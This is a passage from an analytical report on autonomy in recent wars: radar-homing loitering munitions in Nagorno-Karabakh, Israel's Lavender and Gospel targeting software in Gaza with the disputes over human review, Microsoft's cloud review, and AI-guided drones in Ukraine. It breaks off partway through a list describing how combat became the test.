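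Of these weapons, the Harop comes closest to autonomy. It descends from the Harpy, which attacks a radar if its signal matches a stored list of frequencies. The Harop adds a camera and a data link so an operator can choose targets that emit no signal. Watts and Bode describe the same arrangement in the smaller Mini Harpy, which can home in on a transmitting radar fully autonomously but needs an operator to guide it against other targets.

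The type of target therefore helps show whether an attack was automatic. A tank or a rocket launcher does not transmit like a radar, so if a Harop hit one, an operator almost certainly chose it. Only attacks on radars, or on air defence vehicles with their own radar, could have been automatic. The loss records can be used to estimate how many of these attacks there might have been.

### The documented losses

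The main record of equipment losses is the list by Oryx (2020), a group of independent researchers who count a vehicle only if a photograph or video shows it. They have kept adding to the list as images appear, and they warn that the true losses were higher. The later version lists 1,676 Armenian items, with 844 destroyed, 35 damaged, 1 abandoned and 796 captured. Azerbaijan captured 103 of the 255 tanks listed. Drones cannot capture equipment, so nearly half of the Armenian losses listed occurred because soldiers took ground or crews left equipment behind.

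On 2 November 2020, The Dupuy Institute's *Losses in latest Nagorno-Karabakh Conflict* (2020) reproduced Oryx's early figures of 177 tanks lost on the Armenian side and 26 on the Azerbaijani side. It advised considerable caution because the researchers were working from drone footage far from the front.

Oryx labels many entries with the weapon responsible. The table counts those labels for four kinds of target. The remaining losses have another label or none.

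| Armenian equipment | Destroyed | Labelled TB2 | Labelled loitering munition |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tanks | 146 | 85 | 13 |
| Multiple rocket launchers | 75 | 61 | 11 |
| Surface-to-air missile systems | 34 | 19 | 11 |
| Radars | 14 | 6 | 7 |

The TB2, which a human crew controls throughout, accounts for most of the labelled losses. Loitering munitions account for a larger share of the air-defence losses, as expected of weapons designed partly to hunt radars. Their recorded targets include seven radars and five Osa or Tor missile vehicles, which carry their own radars, so about a dozen of the 844 destroyed items are possible cases of automatic homing. Some of these can be ruled out. *Drones in the Nagorno-Karabakh War* (Hecht, 2022) describes how an Azerbaijani drone watched a Tor from a safe distance until the Tor folded its antenna and drove into a garage. Several loitering munitions then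 hit it. With its antenna folded, the Tor gave them no radar signal to follow, so operators must have picked the target.

These labels have weaknesses too. Azerbaijan's defence ministry released most of the strike videos, and it showed only hits. Hecht notes that TB2s shot the vast majority of the footage, including footage of attacks by loitering munitions, so it is sometimes unclear whether the TB2 fired or only spotted the target. Because drones also record their own hits and artillery doesn't, any count based on images probably overstates the drones' share.

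Hecht compared the Oryx list of photographed losses with the total that President Ilham Aliyev announced after the war. The photographed losses came to nearly 60% of the equipment Aliyev claimed to have destroyed, and drones accounted for about 75% of them. That gives 563 certain drone kills, about 45% of Aliyev's total, at a rate of 13 a day. If drones caused the same share of the unphotographed losses, the rate rises to 22 a day. Artillery made up 38% of the photographed drone kills, trucks 28%, and tanks and other armoured vehicles 22%, so most of the strikes fell behind the front line.

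The official figures from both sides are even less reliable. Azerbaijan said it had destroyed 61 air defence targets by 7 October, cut the total to 27 two days later and ended the war claiming 73. Oryx lists 39 missile systems, five of them captured. Armenia claimed to have shot down 264 drones but offered no evidence. Hecht records that the Armenian general Movses Hakobyan resigned nine days after the war and called the defence ministry's official statements lies.

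### How much weak air defence explains

Uzi Rubin, an Israeli missile-defence expert whom Hecht quotes, called the campaign "the first postmodern conflict", in which unmanned aircraft had overwhelmed a conventional army. Hecht disagrees, and the dispute is largely about the air defences the drones faced.

Armenia's air defences were poorly suited to stopping drones, despite appearing formidable. The Strela-10 and Osa systems could not reach a TB2 at the distance from which it fired. The Kub, Krug and S-300 systems were designed for larger and faster aircraft, so they could barely detect a drone. Only the Tor posed a real threat, but Armenia seems to have had about six to cover a mountainous region, and it deployed them singly, so they could not protect one another. A former Armenian commander, quoted in The National's *Azerbaijan fixes up captured Armenian tanks from Nagorno-Karabakh war*,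 said that his side lost half of its anti-aircraft resources and 40% of its artillery on the first morning of the war.

Armenia had some reason to be confident before the war. After a skirmish in July 2020, one of its generals boasted of destroying more than a dozen Israeli-made strike drones within days. Hecht offers two explanations for why Armenia fared worse against drones in September. One is that loitering munitions have to fly close to their targets, where ordinary anti-aircraft guns can hit them, while the new TB2 could strike from up to 8 kilometres away. The other is that Azerbaijan had used its drones sparingly before the war, which lulled Armenia into complacency.

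Casualties are the other reason to doubt that drones won the war alone. Azerbaijan admitted at least 2,900 dead, against nearly 4,000 dead and missing on the Armenian side. An army that only had to occupy ground its drones had cleared would have lost fewer soldiers. Azerbaijan's first ground attacks failed. It also flew about 600 sorties with manned aircraft, and CSIS's *The Air and Missile War in Nagorno-Karabakh* describes heavy use of missiles and rocket artillery alongside the drones. Kofman (2020) called the drones "a tactical sensation" that broadly confirmed old lessons.

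The air defence argument is convincing, but it has limits. Hecht accepts that Azerbaijan would not have done as well without drones, and thinks that better camouflage would not have saved the Armenian units, since the drones' cameras found equipment under nets and in small woods. Drones gave a large gain in power to a country that could not afford a strong air force. Armenia's weakness mainly undermines the prediction that drones would do equally well against a prepared enemy.

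The limits of Armenian electronic warfare help to explain why the Nagorno-Karabakh war revealed so little about autonomy. The Armenians reportedly used a Russian electronic warfare system with success, but only for several days. Azerbaijan's drone crews could keep their data links for the rest of the war, and a force with working links has little need for software that picks targets.

### How governments reacted

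Libya became a precedent for the use of autonomous weapons because of one ambiguous passage, while the war in Nagorno-Karabakh became a precedent for the effectiveness of drones, although very little autonomy is documented there. Arguments that autonomous drones had proved themselves in battle by 2020 combine the autonomy reported in Libya with the success of drones in Nagorno-Karabakh.

The clearest official response to the Kargu-2 claim was Türkiye's denial. No government said that it had let software choose human targets and that this was legal. If anything, Demir's insistence on a clear final order affirmed the human role. *A.I. Drone May Have Acted on Its Own in Attacking Fighters*, a New York Times story copied by News Sniffer, reported that the United Nations declined to comment and noted that independent experts had written the report. Protests about Turkish weapons in Libya mostly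 concerned the embargo, and it is hard to find a government that publicly objected to autonomous targeting there on legal grounds.

The ICRC did not treat Libya as a turning point either. In a statement to the Geneva experts on 3 August 2021, which Rešlová reprints, it said autonomous weapons were mostly used against certain military objects, in places without civilians and under close human supervision. It proposed a ban on using them against people and said its proposals were in line with current military practice. It could hardly have said this if it had considered attacks on Haftar's soldiers an established example of that practice.

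The Standard's *Robot wars may have started* reported that Canada blocked exports of drone components to Türkiye in April 2021, partly because of evidence that Canadian parts had been used in the Nagorno-Karabakh war. Canada objected to where its components had ended up, and how the drones selected their targets played no visible part in the decision. Azerbaijan advertised its strikes by releasing videos throughout the war, and it never had to defend the role of its operators because hardly anyone questioned that role.

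Other governments did not know whether a Kargu-2 had attacked autonomously, so their silence cannot amount to legal acceptance of such an attack. Their silence is still somewhat informative, because the panel's report had gone to the Security Council and any member could have publicly pressed Türkiye for the drone's settings or mission logs. Perhaps they thought the claim was too weak to pursue, or did not want to invite similar questions about their own weapons.

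Governments knew far more about Nagorno-Karabakh, where videos of the strikes were public. Their silence can more plausibly be read as acceptance, but only of what the videos showed. A state that watched the TB2 strikes without objecting accepted, at most, that an army may attack enemy forces with drones flown by its own crews.

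## Gaza: software that recommends targets

Nobody seriously disputes that people approved Israel's strikes on Gaza, but accounts differ on what approval involved. Officers who took part have described a check of about 20 seconds, while the Israeli military (IDF) says its analysts must examine every target independently. Wreckage and strike videos cannot show how carefully an officer checked a target. This uncertainty differs from that in Libya, where outsiders could not tell whether an operator or a program had picked the target.

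Most of what the public knows comes from +972 Magazine's *‘Lavender’* (2024), an investigation by the Israeli journalist Yuval Abraham that also ran in the Hebrew publication Local Call. Abraham spoke to six unnamed intelligence officers who had served in the war and worked with AI-generated targets. +972 shared their accounts with the Guardian (Fortune, 2024), so the Guardian's coverage of them is not separate confirmation.

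Abraham has since described two kinds of military source, according to the Global Investigative Journalism Network (GIJN). Some believe they committed crimes and want Israelis to know, while others "don't see what's wrong with what they did". The second group makes the testimony more credible, because officers who defend a practice have little reason to invent it. But the testimony comes from six people who saw only part of a very large operation and who contradict one another on some points.

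### How the software picks people and buildings

The process began with a policy decision. In earlier wars, the officers said, the army treated only senior commanders as "human targets", people it might bomb at home with civilians present. An officer had to gather evidence of each commander's role, find their home address and establish when they were there. After the Hamas-led attack of 7 October 2023, which killed around 1,200 people, the army extended the category to every member of Hamas's military wing. That meant tens of thousands of people, most of whom Israel had not routinely tracked. Software then made such a long list workable.

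Lavender supplied the names. The officers said it drew on mass surveillance of most of Gaza's 2.3 million residents and gave almost everyone a rating from 1 to 100 for how likely they were to be a militant. Human Rights Watch (2024) worked out the probable method from a presentation given in February 2023 by the head of AI at Unit 8200, Israel's signals intelligence unit. The method is called positive-unlabelled learning, and it runs roughly like this:

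1. Analysts feed in data on people they already regard as militants.
2. The program finds features that these people share, such as contacts or phone habits.
3. It looks for the same features in the rest of the population, whom nobody has labelled as militant or civilian, and scores each person by resemblance.
4. Officers set a threshold, and anyone who scores above it becomes a potential target.

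Human Rights Watch objects that this involves a lot of guesswork, since most of the data points about a large population are unconfirmed. The features may also have innocent explanations. A 2021 book by Yossi Sariel, then the head of Unit 8200, describes a similar "target machine" and suggests signs such as belonging to a WhatsApp group with a known militant or often changing phones and addresses. Férey and de Roucy-Rochegonde point out that journalists and human rights activists also changed phones regularly, and that displaced people used any phone they could find to reach their families. On 13 October 2023 Israel ordered more than a million people to leave northern Gaza, so a new address or phone probably soon became a much weaker sign that someone was a militant.

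Lavender's training examples of "militants" were also loosely chosen. A source who worked with the data scientists told +972 Magazine that they had trained the program partly on employees of the Hamas-run Internal Security Ministry and on civil defence workers. A program trained this way will flag more people like them. A senior officer whom the magazine calls B. said that the army lowered the threshold for attack on days when it ran short of targets. When the army defined a Hamas operative more broadly, the program began to flag police officers and civil defence staff.

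The IDF rejected this description in a written response to the Guardian. It denied using any AI system that "tries to predict whether a person is a terrorist" and called Lavender "simply a database" for cross-referencing intelligence. This is hard to reconcile with a 2023 talk at Tel Aviv University by the IDF's AI chief. In footage that +972 Magazine obtained, the officer said a program rated people by their similarity to known militants: "We rank the results and determine the threshold". One program may produce the ratings while a database called Lavender stores them. The IDF's response would then describe the database accurately but still be misleading about the process.

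The army has been more open about the Gospel, which proposes buildings. The army's website described such a tool in 2020 and mentioned the Gospel by name in 2023. According to Human Rights Watch, the Gospel proposes tunnels and other military sites, the family homes of suspected militants, and "power targets", which are civilian structures that the army attacks to shock residents into putting pressure on Hamas. IHL has no category for power targets, so an attacker would still have to show that each building was a military objective. Less is known about how the Gospel works than about how Lavender does, though the method is probably similar.

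According to OPB's *Israel is using an AI system to find targets in Gaza* (2023), the Israeli military says the Gospel finds enemy fighters and equipment quickly and reduces civilian casualties. The claim about speed is easy to believe. By mid-December 2023 Israel had struck more than 22,000 targets, and its officers have said publicly that such tools produce in days as many targets as once took a year. An earlier +972 investigation described the Gospel as generating targets "almost automatically", and The Conversation repeated a former intelligence officer's description of it as "a mass assassination factory". These accounts describe how fast the software proposes targets, but not how many of them officers then reject. The claim about civilian casualties is much weaker. *The Israel Defense Forces' Use of AI in Gaza*, from the London defence think tank RUSI, judges that the army used AI more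 for speed than for accuracy.

### From a name to an air strike

Lavender was at first an auxiliary tool. About two weeks into the war, the officers said, intelligence staff hand-checked a random sample of several hundred of its names and found that about 90% had some affiliation with Hamas. The army then allowed officers to adopt the lists without asking why the program had chosen a person or looking at the raw intelligence. For junior targets, the only remaining check was whether the person was a man, because the armed groups have no women in their military wings. B. could usually tell from a recording of the person's voice.

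A tracking program called Where's Daddy? then followed the person's phone and alerted an officer when it entered a particular place, often the family home. Human Rights Watch confirmed that the military uses a tool with this function but could not confirm the other technical details. It argues that phone data alone is too inaccurate for such attacks, since the location is approximate and the phone may have changed hands. B. said that most of Lavender's mistakes occurred when a militant had given a phone to a son, an older brother or a stranger, and the army bombed that person's house. Another officer remembered adding about 1,200 people to the tracking system in one day, without asking a superior, because the number of attacks had fallen.

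The officers then had to choose a weapon and estimate the harm to civilians. Three of them said that precise bombs were expensive, so the army attacked junior targets only with unguided ones, which usually destroyed the whole house. A junior target in a tower block might therefore escape attack. Software estimated how many civilians were at home, but +972 Magazine reports that it miscounted. Sometimes nobody checked again before the strike, and the bomb fell after the target had left.

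A fourth tool estimated how many civilians remained in an area. It divided Gaza into 620 blocks and used signals from more than a million phones to estimate how far each block had emptied. Officers told journalists that these estimates helped the army decide which actions and weapons it could use in each area. The tool could undercount civilians because a phone with a flat battery looks like a person who has left, and Israel had cut the power lines into Gaza. In May 2024 Human Rights Watch found what appeared to be data from such a system in the source code of the army's public evacuation website, apparently published by mistake. The data included population figures that matched a ten-year-old census. This is some of the best evidence about any of the four tools because it does not depend on testimony.

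The table sets the officers' main claims beside the military's answers.

| Point in dispute | Unnamed officers, as +972 Magazine reported | Israeli military, in the IDF response |
|---|---|---|
| People marked | 37,000 at the peak | The database is "not a list of confirmed military operatives eligible to attack" |
| Error rate | About 10%, known in advance | No rate given; analysts verify that targets are lawful |
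| Time per approval | About 20 seconds for a junior target | No time given; directives require an independent examination |
| Permitted civilian deaths | Up to 15 or 20 for a junior target; on several occasions more than 100 for a commander | No fixed limits; an individual assessment for each target |
| Weapon for junior targets | Unguided bombs only | Munitions chosen target by target; a "clear majority" are precision-guided |

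The two accounts contradict each other less than they appear to. The IDF response mostly describes what directives require, and officers may have skipped a required check. Most bombs in the campaign may have been guided even if those dropped on junior targets were not. CNN reported a US intelligence estimate that about 45% were unguided, which would mean a slim majority were guided. *Expedient or Reckless?* (Opinio Juris, 2024) observes that the military does not appear to deny using digital tools to produce targets on a large scale. The accounts do conflict over the limits on civilian deaths, because the army either set standard numbers or judged each strike separately.

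Those limits also differ sharply from recent American practice. Peter Gersten, a US general who helped to command the campaign against Islamic State, told a defence magazine in 2021 that the number of civilian deaths a low-level commander could permit was typically zero. An attack expected to kill 15 civilians needed special permission from the head of US Central Command. If the officers' figures are right, people set the Israeli limits, and they would have been just as deadly if applied to a handwritten list of targets.

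The officers disagree about dates. One said the mass bombing of junior members lasted only a week or two and stopped mainly to save bombs. Others said approval to rely on Lavender came about two weeks into the war. One said the army put everyone on its lists into the tracking systems some weeks later, when ground troops were already in Gaza. B. remembered the civilian limit falling from 15 to five after the first week and then rising again. The officers may be describing different units, but it is unclear whether the 20-second check was standard for days or for months. By April 2024, sources said, the army had stopped mass-producing junior targets, partly because of American pressure.

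### What the reported numbers imply

Suppose that the officers' figures are correct and that every person marked at the peak went through the short check:

- People wrongly marked: 37,000 × 10% = 3,700
- Review time: 37,000 × 20 seconds = 740,000 seconds, or about 206 hours

Ten officers working eight-hour days could approve the whole list in under three days. The longer examination, at an hour per case, would take them about 460 working days.

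Workload doesn't fully explain the short check. B. spoke of doing "dozens" of approvals a day, and three dozen at 20 seconds each take only 12 minutes. B. presumably had other duties, but 12 minutes of checks a day doesn't suggest a lack of time to look further. More likely, the army did not think a junior target was worth more effort. Another officer told +972 Magazine that it made no sense to invest manpower in checking a junior militant and that one had to live with the margin of error.

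No reliable public count exists of how many of the 37,000 people on the list the army attacked, so the figure of 3,700 should not be read as a death toll. It would also be a mistake to multiply the list by the number of civilian deaths permitted per target. That would give 555,000 to 740,000 dead civilians, whereas Gaza's Health Ministry counted about 15,000 Palestinians killed in the first six weeks. Either most people on the list were never attacked at home or most attacks killed far fewer civilians than the limit allowed, and probably both. The list was also much longer than the 22,000 targets of all kinds that Israel had struck by mid-December 2023.

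The error rate is less certain than it appears. If the sample contained 300 names, sampling error alone means the true rate could be anywhere from about 7% to 13%, or roughly 2,400 to 5,000 people. The army also measured the rate once, early in the war. This is a larger problem because a lower threshold normally lets in more mistakes, and the list was probably longest when the threshold was low.

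It is also unclear what counted as a mistake. The sample was checked for affiliation with Hamas, which ran Gaza's police and ministries as well as an armed wing. A civil servant could count as a correct result despite being a civilian protected by law. The share of people on the list whom the army could not lawfully attack may therefore have been well above 10%.

### What later research confirmed

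Later work has added more on the legal consequences than on the disputed figures. RUSI concluded in 2024 that nobody could fully judge the reported claims unless the military opened its systems to outsiders. Human Rights Watch could not document when or where the army used the tools, or how far it combined them with other intelligence. Its June 2026 briefing still relied on the +972 investigation for the 20-second check and the known error rate. The figures of 37,000, 10% and 20 seconds therefore still rest on testimony, which the army's own publications and lectures support in outline.

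Research from 2025 and 2026 helps explain why an officer might approve a bad recommendation. One cause is automation bias, the tendency to trust a computer's output too much, even when other information contradicts it. Human Rights Watch adds that officers often cannot see how a program reached its result, so they cannot tell that it is unreliable. It cites a 2026 article in the *International Review of the Red Cross* by Elisenda Calvet-Martínez and Andrea Farrés-Jiménez, who write that the speed and volume of recommendations can overwhelm an operator and encourage expediency.

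Automation bias only partly explains the reported use of Lavender. According to the officers, the army told them to treat the program's output much like an order and did not require them to examine the evidence. An officer who follows that instruction is obeying a superior, whether or not they trust the software. Training officers to be more sceptical of computers would do little good if the procedure gave them nothing else to look at.

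### Whether a quick approval is human control

Lavender and the Gospel fall outside most definitions of an autonomous weapon because they neither carry nor fire anything. Human Rights Watch, which has long campaigned for a ban on autonomous weapons, says the Israeli tools are not such weapons because a person decides separately whether to attack and then carries out the strike. The Geneva experts' 2026 description excludes them for the same reason, so the draft rules would cover this software at best indirectly. The description allows for a system whose parts are spread out, but treating Lavender, the tracking program and the aircraft as a single weapon is a strained reading as long as an officer has to approve the target and a pilot has to release the bomb.

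One argument for counting a short approval as human control is that people also made the other decisions. Commanders chose whom to treat as a target and accepted the error rate, and officers set the threshold and picked the bomb. The law does not set a minimum review time, and an officer with a well-prepared file might confirm a target properly in 20 seconds. Factories also control quality by checking a sample and then trusting the process. B. went further, telling +972 Magazine that cold statistics deserved more trust than soldiers grieving for friends. This is a serious argument because angry and exhausted people do misidentify targets.

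The opposing argument is that the reviewer could learn too little about each target. Attackers must verify targets and, in case of doubt, presume that a person is a civilian. Under the reported procedure, an officer could catch Lavender's mistake if it had marked a woman, but if it had marked a male nurse who had a militant's old phone, the officer would hear a man's voice and approve the strike. B. described having "zero added value as a human, apart from being a stamp of approval". The comparison with a factory also fails, because a manufacturer who accepts a 10% defect rate can replace the faulty goods, whereas an army can't undo a mistaken killing.

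The second case is the stronger one if the officers' account is accurate. People controlled the campaign and remain responsible for it, but nobody exercised much judgement over whether a particular man was a militant. A rule requiring a second, independent source of evidence for each target would catch many of the errors that the officers described. Making officers spend five minutes on each target would achieve little if they still had only a name and a voice recording.

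The IDF says that its directives require an independent examination of each target, and it has not claimed that the short check is enough under the law. Under the *Nicaragua* reasoning, that position lends some support to the expectation that a person must really decide. The officers' attitudes, which are the relevant evidence under Bode's account of military routine, weigh against that expectation. Several officers thought the short check sensible for junior targets, and B. said that Lavender "has proven itself".

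### The companies that supplied the cloud

Surveillance of a whole population needs a lot of data storage, and Israel's defence ministry buys some of its cloud and AI services from American companies. Microsoft (2025) said in May that year that it had reviewed documents, interviewed dozens of employees and found no evidence that anyone had used its Azure cloud or AI services to target or harm people in Gaza. It supplied the ministry with software, cloud storage and AI services, including translation. After 7 October it also gave limited emergency help to find hostages, approving some requests and refusing others.

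This assurance covered less than it seemed to. Microsoft acknowledged that it could not see what customers did with its software on their own servers. It also could not see into the ministry's government cloud, which other companies supplied. *Business responsibility in the Israeli-Palestine conflict*, from the Institute for Human Rights and Business, attributes the clean result partly to the best-informed employees telling the reviewers the least.

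On 6 August 2025 the Guardian reported that an Israeli military unit was using Microsoft's Azure cloud platform to store recordings of Palestinians' phone calls, collected through mass surveillance in Gaza and the West Bank. Microsoft hired the law firm Covington & Burling to investigate. On 25 September Microsoft's president, Brad Smith, wrote in *Update on ongoing Microsoft review* (Smith, 2025) that the company had found evidence supporting parts of the story, including the Israeli defence ministry's use of AI services and of Azure storage in the Netherlands, and had therefore disabled certain subscriptions. IHRB identifies the customer as Unit 8200 and thinks this may be the first time since the war began that a major American technology company has withdrawn a product from the Israeli army.

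Microsoft acted under its rule against the mass surveillance of civilians. Smith made no finding about air strikes or how officers approved them. The company could not say whether the stored calls had helped to select targets because, to respect customer privacy, it examined only its own business records, such as accounts and emails. The decision is good evidence that a supplier will enforce a limit on surveillance, but weak evidence of any new standard for targeting.

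The inquiry ended in June 2026 with the same factual findings. In its *Summary of 2025 External Investigation and Follow Up*, Microsoft promised stricter reviews before it signs national security contracts and pointed to a new channel for employees to raise concerns anonymously. *Microsoft to tighten human rights measures after inquiry* (Davies and Abraham, 2026) reported that the company will also change how it oversees employees with security clearances from foreign governments. This may be the most useful change, because an employee whose clearance forbids discussing a project cannot easily warn head office about it. The Decoder noted that nobody had examined the contents of the military data and that the summary left out staff departures from Microsoft's Israeli subsidiary. According to IHRB, these included its general manager.

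The cut-off seems to have had little military effect. Straight Arrow's *Microsoft cuts off Israeli surveillance use of its tech* reports that an Israeli official told CNN it had not impaired the army's operational capabilities. An official would probably say that in any case, but the ministry did have alternatives, and a company's terms of service can restrain an army only if the army has nowhere else to take its data. Microsoft cites press reports that the ministry planned to move the data to a competitor's cloud, and Microsoft still sells the ministry other services. Google and Amazon also work for the ministry, and the digital rights group EFF says neither has responded to criticism as fully as Microsoft.

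## Ukraine: drone autonomy and testing in combat

The officers who used Lavender had little more than a name and a voice recording to check, whereas a Ukrainian drone pilot usually sees the target on a screen. The pilot's problem is keeping the radio link to the drone, because Russia and Ukraine jam each other's drones on a large scale. Both have given software more of the pilot's work so that an attack can continue after the link fails. In late 2026, most of this software still needed a person to pick the target, but Russia had probably sent into combat at least one type of drone that picks its own.

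### Why jamming favours software

The most common attack drone in this war is the first-person-view (FPV) drone, a small quadcopter that a pilot steers through its onboard camera. The video and the pilot's commands travel by radio, and a jammer blocks them by broadcasting noise on the same frequencies. Kateryna Bondar, a former adviser to the Ukrainian government, drew on dozens of interviews with officials and manufacturers for CSIS's *Ukraine’s Future Vision and Current Capabilities for Waging AI-Enabled Autonomous Warfare*, published in March 2025. It describes portable Russian jammers that protect an area of 200 to 300 metres around a valuable target, and larger ones that reach much further. Hills and buildings also block the signal, and Ukraine's jammers often disrupt its own drones.

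How much the software has to do depends on where the drone loses its link to the pilot. If the pilot spots a truck from a kilometre away and the link fails 300 metres short of it, the software only has to keep steering towards the truck. Jamming close to the target therefore creates demand for this kind of terminal guidance. Jamming over a wide area can cut the link before the pilot sees a target. The drone is then wasted unless it can find one without help, so there is demand for drones that choose targets themselves.

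Kirichenko (2025) notes in *How Will Artificial Intelligence Impact Battlefield Operations?* that both sides also avoid jamming by flying drones on fibre-optic cables. But a long cable is heavy, so the drone carries less explosive and cannot fly for as long. Autonomy software adds almost no weight and costs little. The Fourth Law, a Ukrainian company, makes a guidance module for about $50 to $100. According to LB.ua's *Спинити розвиток вже неможливо* (2026), armies are using more AI-guided drones and jamming may be losing its effect.

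### From manual piloting to target selection

Drones in this war differ in how much of an attack the software carries out:

1. Manual piloting: a person flies the drone all the way to the target.
2. Assisted flight: software holds the drone's course or navigates without GPS.
3. Terminal guidance: the pilot picks a target and software flies the last stretch.
4. Target recognition: software marks possible targets on the screen and the pilot chooses among them.
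5. Target selection: software finds a target, chooses it and attacks.

Only a drone that does the last of these is an autonomous weapon. Manufacturers and journalists often call the others autonomous too, so the table separates what each army has fielded from what companies have tested or announced.

| Function | Ukraine, late 2026 | Russia, late 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Terminal guidance | Fielded and in serial production | Fielded; standard on the mass-produced Molniya |
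| Target recognition | Fielded | Fielded on the V2U |
| Selection of ground targets | In development; no well-documented combat use | Probably fielded on the V2U; announced for the Geran-4 |
| Drones that coordinate as a group | Small trials by early 2025 | Possible on the V2U; other swarms only announced |

Terminal guidance is easy to use. In a demonstration that The Fourth Law gave to CSIS, the pilot found a moving truck in the video and flipped a switch. A red square appeared around the truck, and one algorithm then tracked it while another flew the drone. Ukrainian troops use such software for the last few hundred metres to the target, according to the BBC's *The new AI arms race changing the war in Ukraine*. It was still rare in 2024, when Ukraine began buying 10,000 AI-enhanced drones, equal to about 0.5% of the nearly 2 million drones it built that year.

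Some successful Ukrainian attacks that look autonomous relied on human operators. In December 2024, Ukrainian forces attacked Russian positions near the village of Lyptsi with dozens of ground robots and FPV drones and no infantry, but people steered all the machines remotely. The Lyutyi, a long-range drone that CSIS credits with up to 80% of successful attacks on Russian oil refineries, can fly parts of its route without a pilot, but a person mostly handles the final approach.

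Reports from 2026 describe wider use, though they are often unclear about who picks the target. Trench Art's *Suddenly, Ukraine's A.I. Drones Are Everywhere* (2026) calls the Hornet, made by Swift Beat, an autonomous attack drone and says such drones are pounding Russian supply lines. The headline of Martyshchenko's report for Radio Svoboda that October describes attacks "without an operator", but the summary quotes someone who marvels that the AI detects a target a kilometre away, before the person does, and marks it with a square. That sounds like target recognition, with a pilot still watching the screen.

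Drone autonomy has probably advanced furthest in air defence. In August 2025 Ukraine began using human-piloted interceptor drones against Russia's Shahed attack drones. By June 2026 AI-driven systems had destroyed dozens of Russian drones, according to *AI Is Making Ukraine Anti-Drone Systems Faster, More Accurate and Deadlier* (Varenikova, 2026). A mistake here is much less likely to kill a civilian, because the target is an unmanned aircraft.

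### Russia's drones and the case of the V2U

Russia has spread terminal guidance by building it into a cheap drone, the Molniya, a fixed-wing aircraft of foam and plywood that volunteers first built in garage workshops. The basic model costs about $300, compared with roughly $50,000 for a Lancet. Russian forces reportedly launched about 2,200 Molniya-2s in September 2025 but only about 400 Lancets. Bondar (2026), in *How Russia Is Building a Sovereign Drone Ecosystem for AI-Driven Autonomy*, finds that all mass-produced versions of the Molniya now include basic AI. The operator locks onto a target, and the software tracks it by contrast and movement without identifying whether it is a tank or a bus.

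The Lancet still depends mainly on its operator. Its Russian maker, ZALA Aero, publicised a Lancet attack on a Ukrainian sea drone. The upgraded model's reported features suggested that AI had guided the final approach, but Ukrainian specialists who studied the footage thought the flight path looked human-controlled. Another Russian company, Kronshtadt, has promoted drone swarms since 2021, but Bondar found no sign that anyone has used them in combat.

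Russia's V2U is a small attack drone with a warhead of up to 3 kilograms and a range of about 40 to 60 kilometres. The drones that Ukraine intercepted in June and July 2025 had mobile-network modems that could have connected them to an operator. Those from October and November had no modem or other means of outside communication, but they had a camera and an Nvidia computer that reportedly ran an image-recognition network. In 2025, Bondar told Nover in *In Ukraine's AI-enabled war against Russia, humans still call the shots* that "killer robots" were not yet on the battlefield in Ukraine. A year later, Bondar concluded that Russia had "likely" fielded a fully autonomous system and was continuing to develop it despite civilian casualties.

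This is much better evidence than the UN panel had for the Kargu-2 in Libya, because an operator cannot choose a target in flight for a drone with no radio. However, someone could have entered a target's coordinates before launch. If a V2U without a modem hit a vehicle that had arrived after the drone took off, that would prove the drone had selected the target itself.

Bondar illustrates target selection with an incident in May 2025, when seven V2Us reportedly left their planned route after detecting a group of vehicles and civilians, circled and then attacked. This does not quite show that the drones selected the target themselves. It happened before the intercepts of June and July, when V2Us still contained modems, so an operator may have been in contact with them. Most of the evidence also comes from Ukrainian intelligence and technical specialists, who have a reason to present Russian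 weapons as unlawful. Even so, the hardware can be inspected, and "likely" seems the right word.

Other Russian claims are harder to assess. Ukrainian sources said in December 2024 that Russia was putting AI into its Shaheds, according to Bondar's *Inside Russia’s plan to build autonomous drone swarms*. Frontliner's *Russia’s approach to using AI in the war against Ukraine* dates the first confirmed combat use of a Shahed with a camera and an AI module to June 2025. It also reports that in 2026 Russia unveiled the Geran-4, which it describes as finding and striking targets without help, though the unveiling does not show that the drone can do this at the front.

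*Ukraine war speeding lethal race toward fully autonomous drones* (McAuliffe, 2026) reported in September that fully autonomous drones did not yet dominate the battlefield, but that hundreds or thousands of them were plausible within a few years. The next month, *How AI drones are influencing the course of the Ukraine war* (Kakissis, 2026) reported President Volodymyr Zelenskyy's warning that AI could lead battlefield decisions as soon as 2027.

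### What the hit rates show

The best-known argument for AI guidance is that it makes drones hit more often. According to Kirichenko (2025), writing for the US Army War College, AI has raised the accuracy of Ukraine's FPV drones from 30–50% to around 80%. The expected number of drones per hit is 1 divided by the hit rate:

- At 40%, the middle of the old range: 1 ÷ 0.4 = 2.5 drones per hit
- At 80%: 1 ÷ 0.8 = 1.25 drones per hit

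An army could then hit the same number of targets with half as many drones. The difference is greater for a target that must not escape. If each attempt is independent, two drones will both miss 36% of the time at the lower rate and 4% of the time at the higher one.

The interviews for CSIS suggest an even larger gain, mainly because they start from a lower rate.

| Source | Without AI guidance | With AI guidance | Drones per hit |
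|---|---|---|---|
| Kirichenko | 30–50% | About 80% | From 2–3.3 to 1.25 |
| CSIS, general estimate | 10–20% | 70–80% | From 5–10 to 1.25–1.4 |
| CSIS, highly skilled pilots | 30–50% | No figure | 2–3.3 without guidance |
| CSIS, direct estimate of drones needed | No figure | No figure | From 8–9 to 1–2 |

Kirichenko's starting range matches the one CSIS gives for highly skilled pilots, so the two accounts may differ only in which pilots they use as the baseline. If so, guidance roughly doubles a very good pilot's hit rate and raises an ordinary pilot's about fivefold. CSIS says that strikes become "three to four times" more likely to succeed, but its own ranges support this only if the hit rate without guidance was close to 20%.

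None of these figures comes from a published count of launches and hits. Kirichenko gives no source for the 80%. GZERO Media's *Ukraine deploys AI-powered drones against Russia* gives the same number as what new drones "could achieve" if successful, so people may have repeated a forecast as if it were a result. CSIS says that interviewees from several military organisations and companies agreed on its figures, but some of those companies sell guidance systems. "Hit" is also a loose term. CSIS notes that Ukrainian forces expect the drone to land within a "reasonable radius" of the target and that a struck tank may survive.

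Conditions probably differed too. Crews may save guided drones for clear days and large vehicles, which make hits easier. Some guidance systems also don't work. Viktor Sakharchuk, who runs the Ukrainian company Twist Robotics, told Kirichenko that poorly trained build-your-own kits reached the front in large numbers in 2024 and quickly failed.

It is still plausible that guidance raises the hit rate, because it helps at the moment when jamming most often defeats a pilot. Even on the fairly pessimistic assumption that guidance only doubles the hit rate, a $100 module pays for itself on any drone that costs more than $100. Guidance also shortens training. Soldiers can learn to use the autonomous functions in 30 minutes to a day, so an army short of experienced pilots has a strong reason to rely on software.

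### How combat became the test

Both armies improve these systems while using them. In outline, the process is a loop:

1. A unit reports a need, such as a drone that can get past a new jammer.
2. A company supplies a prototype and shows the crew how to use it.
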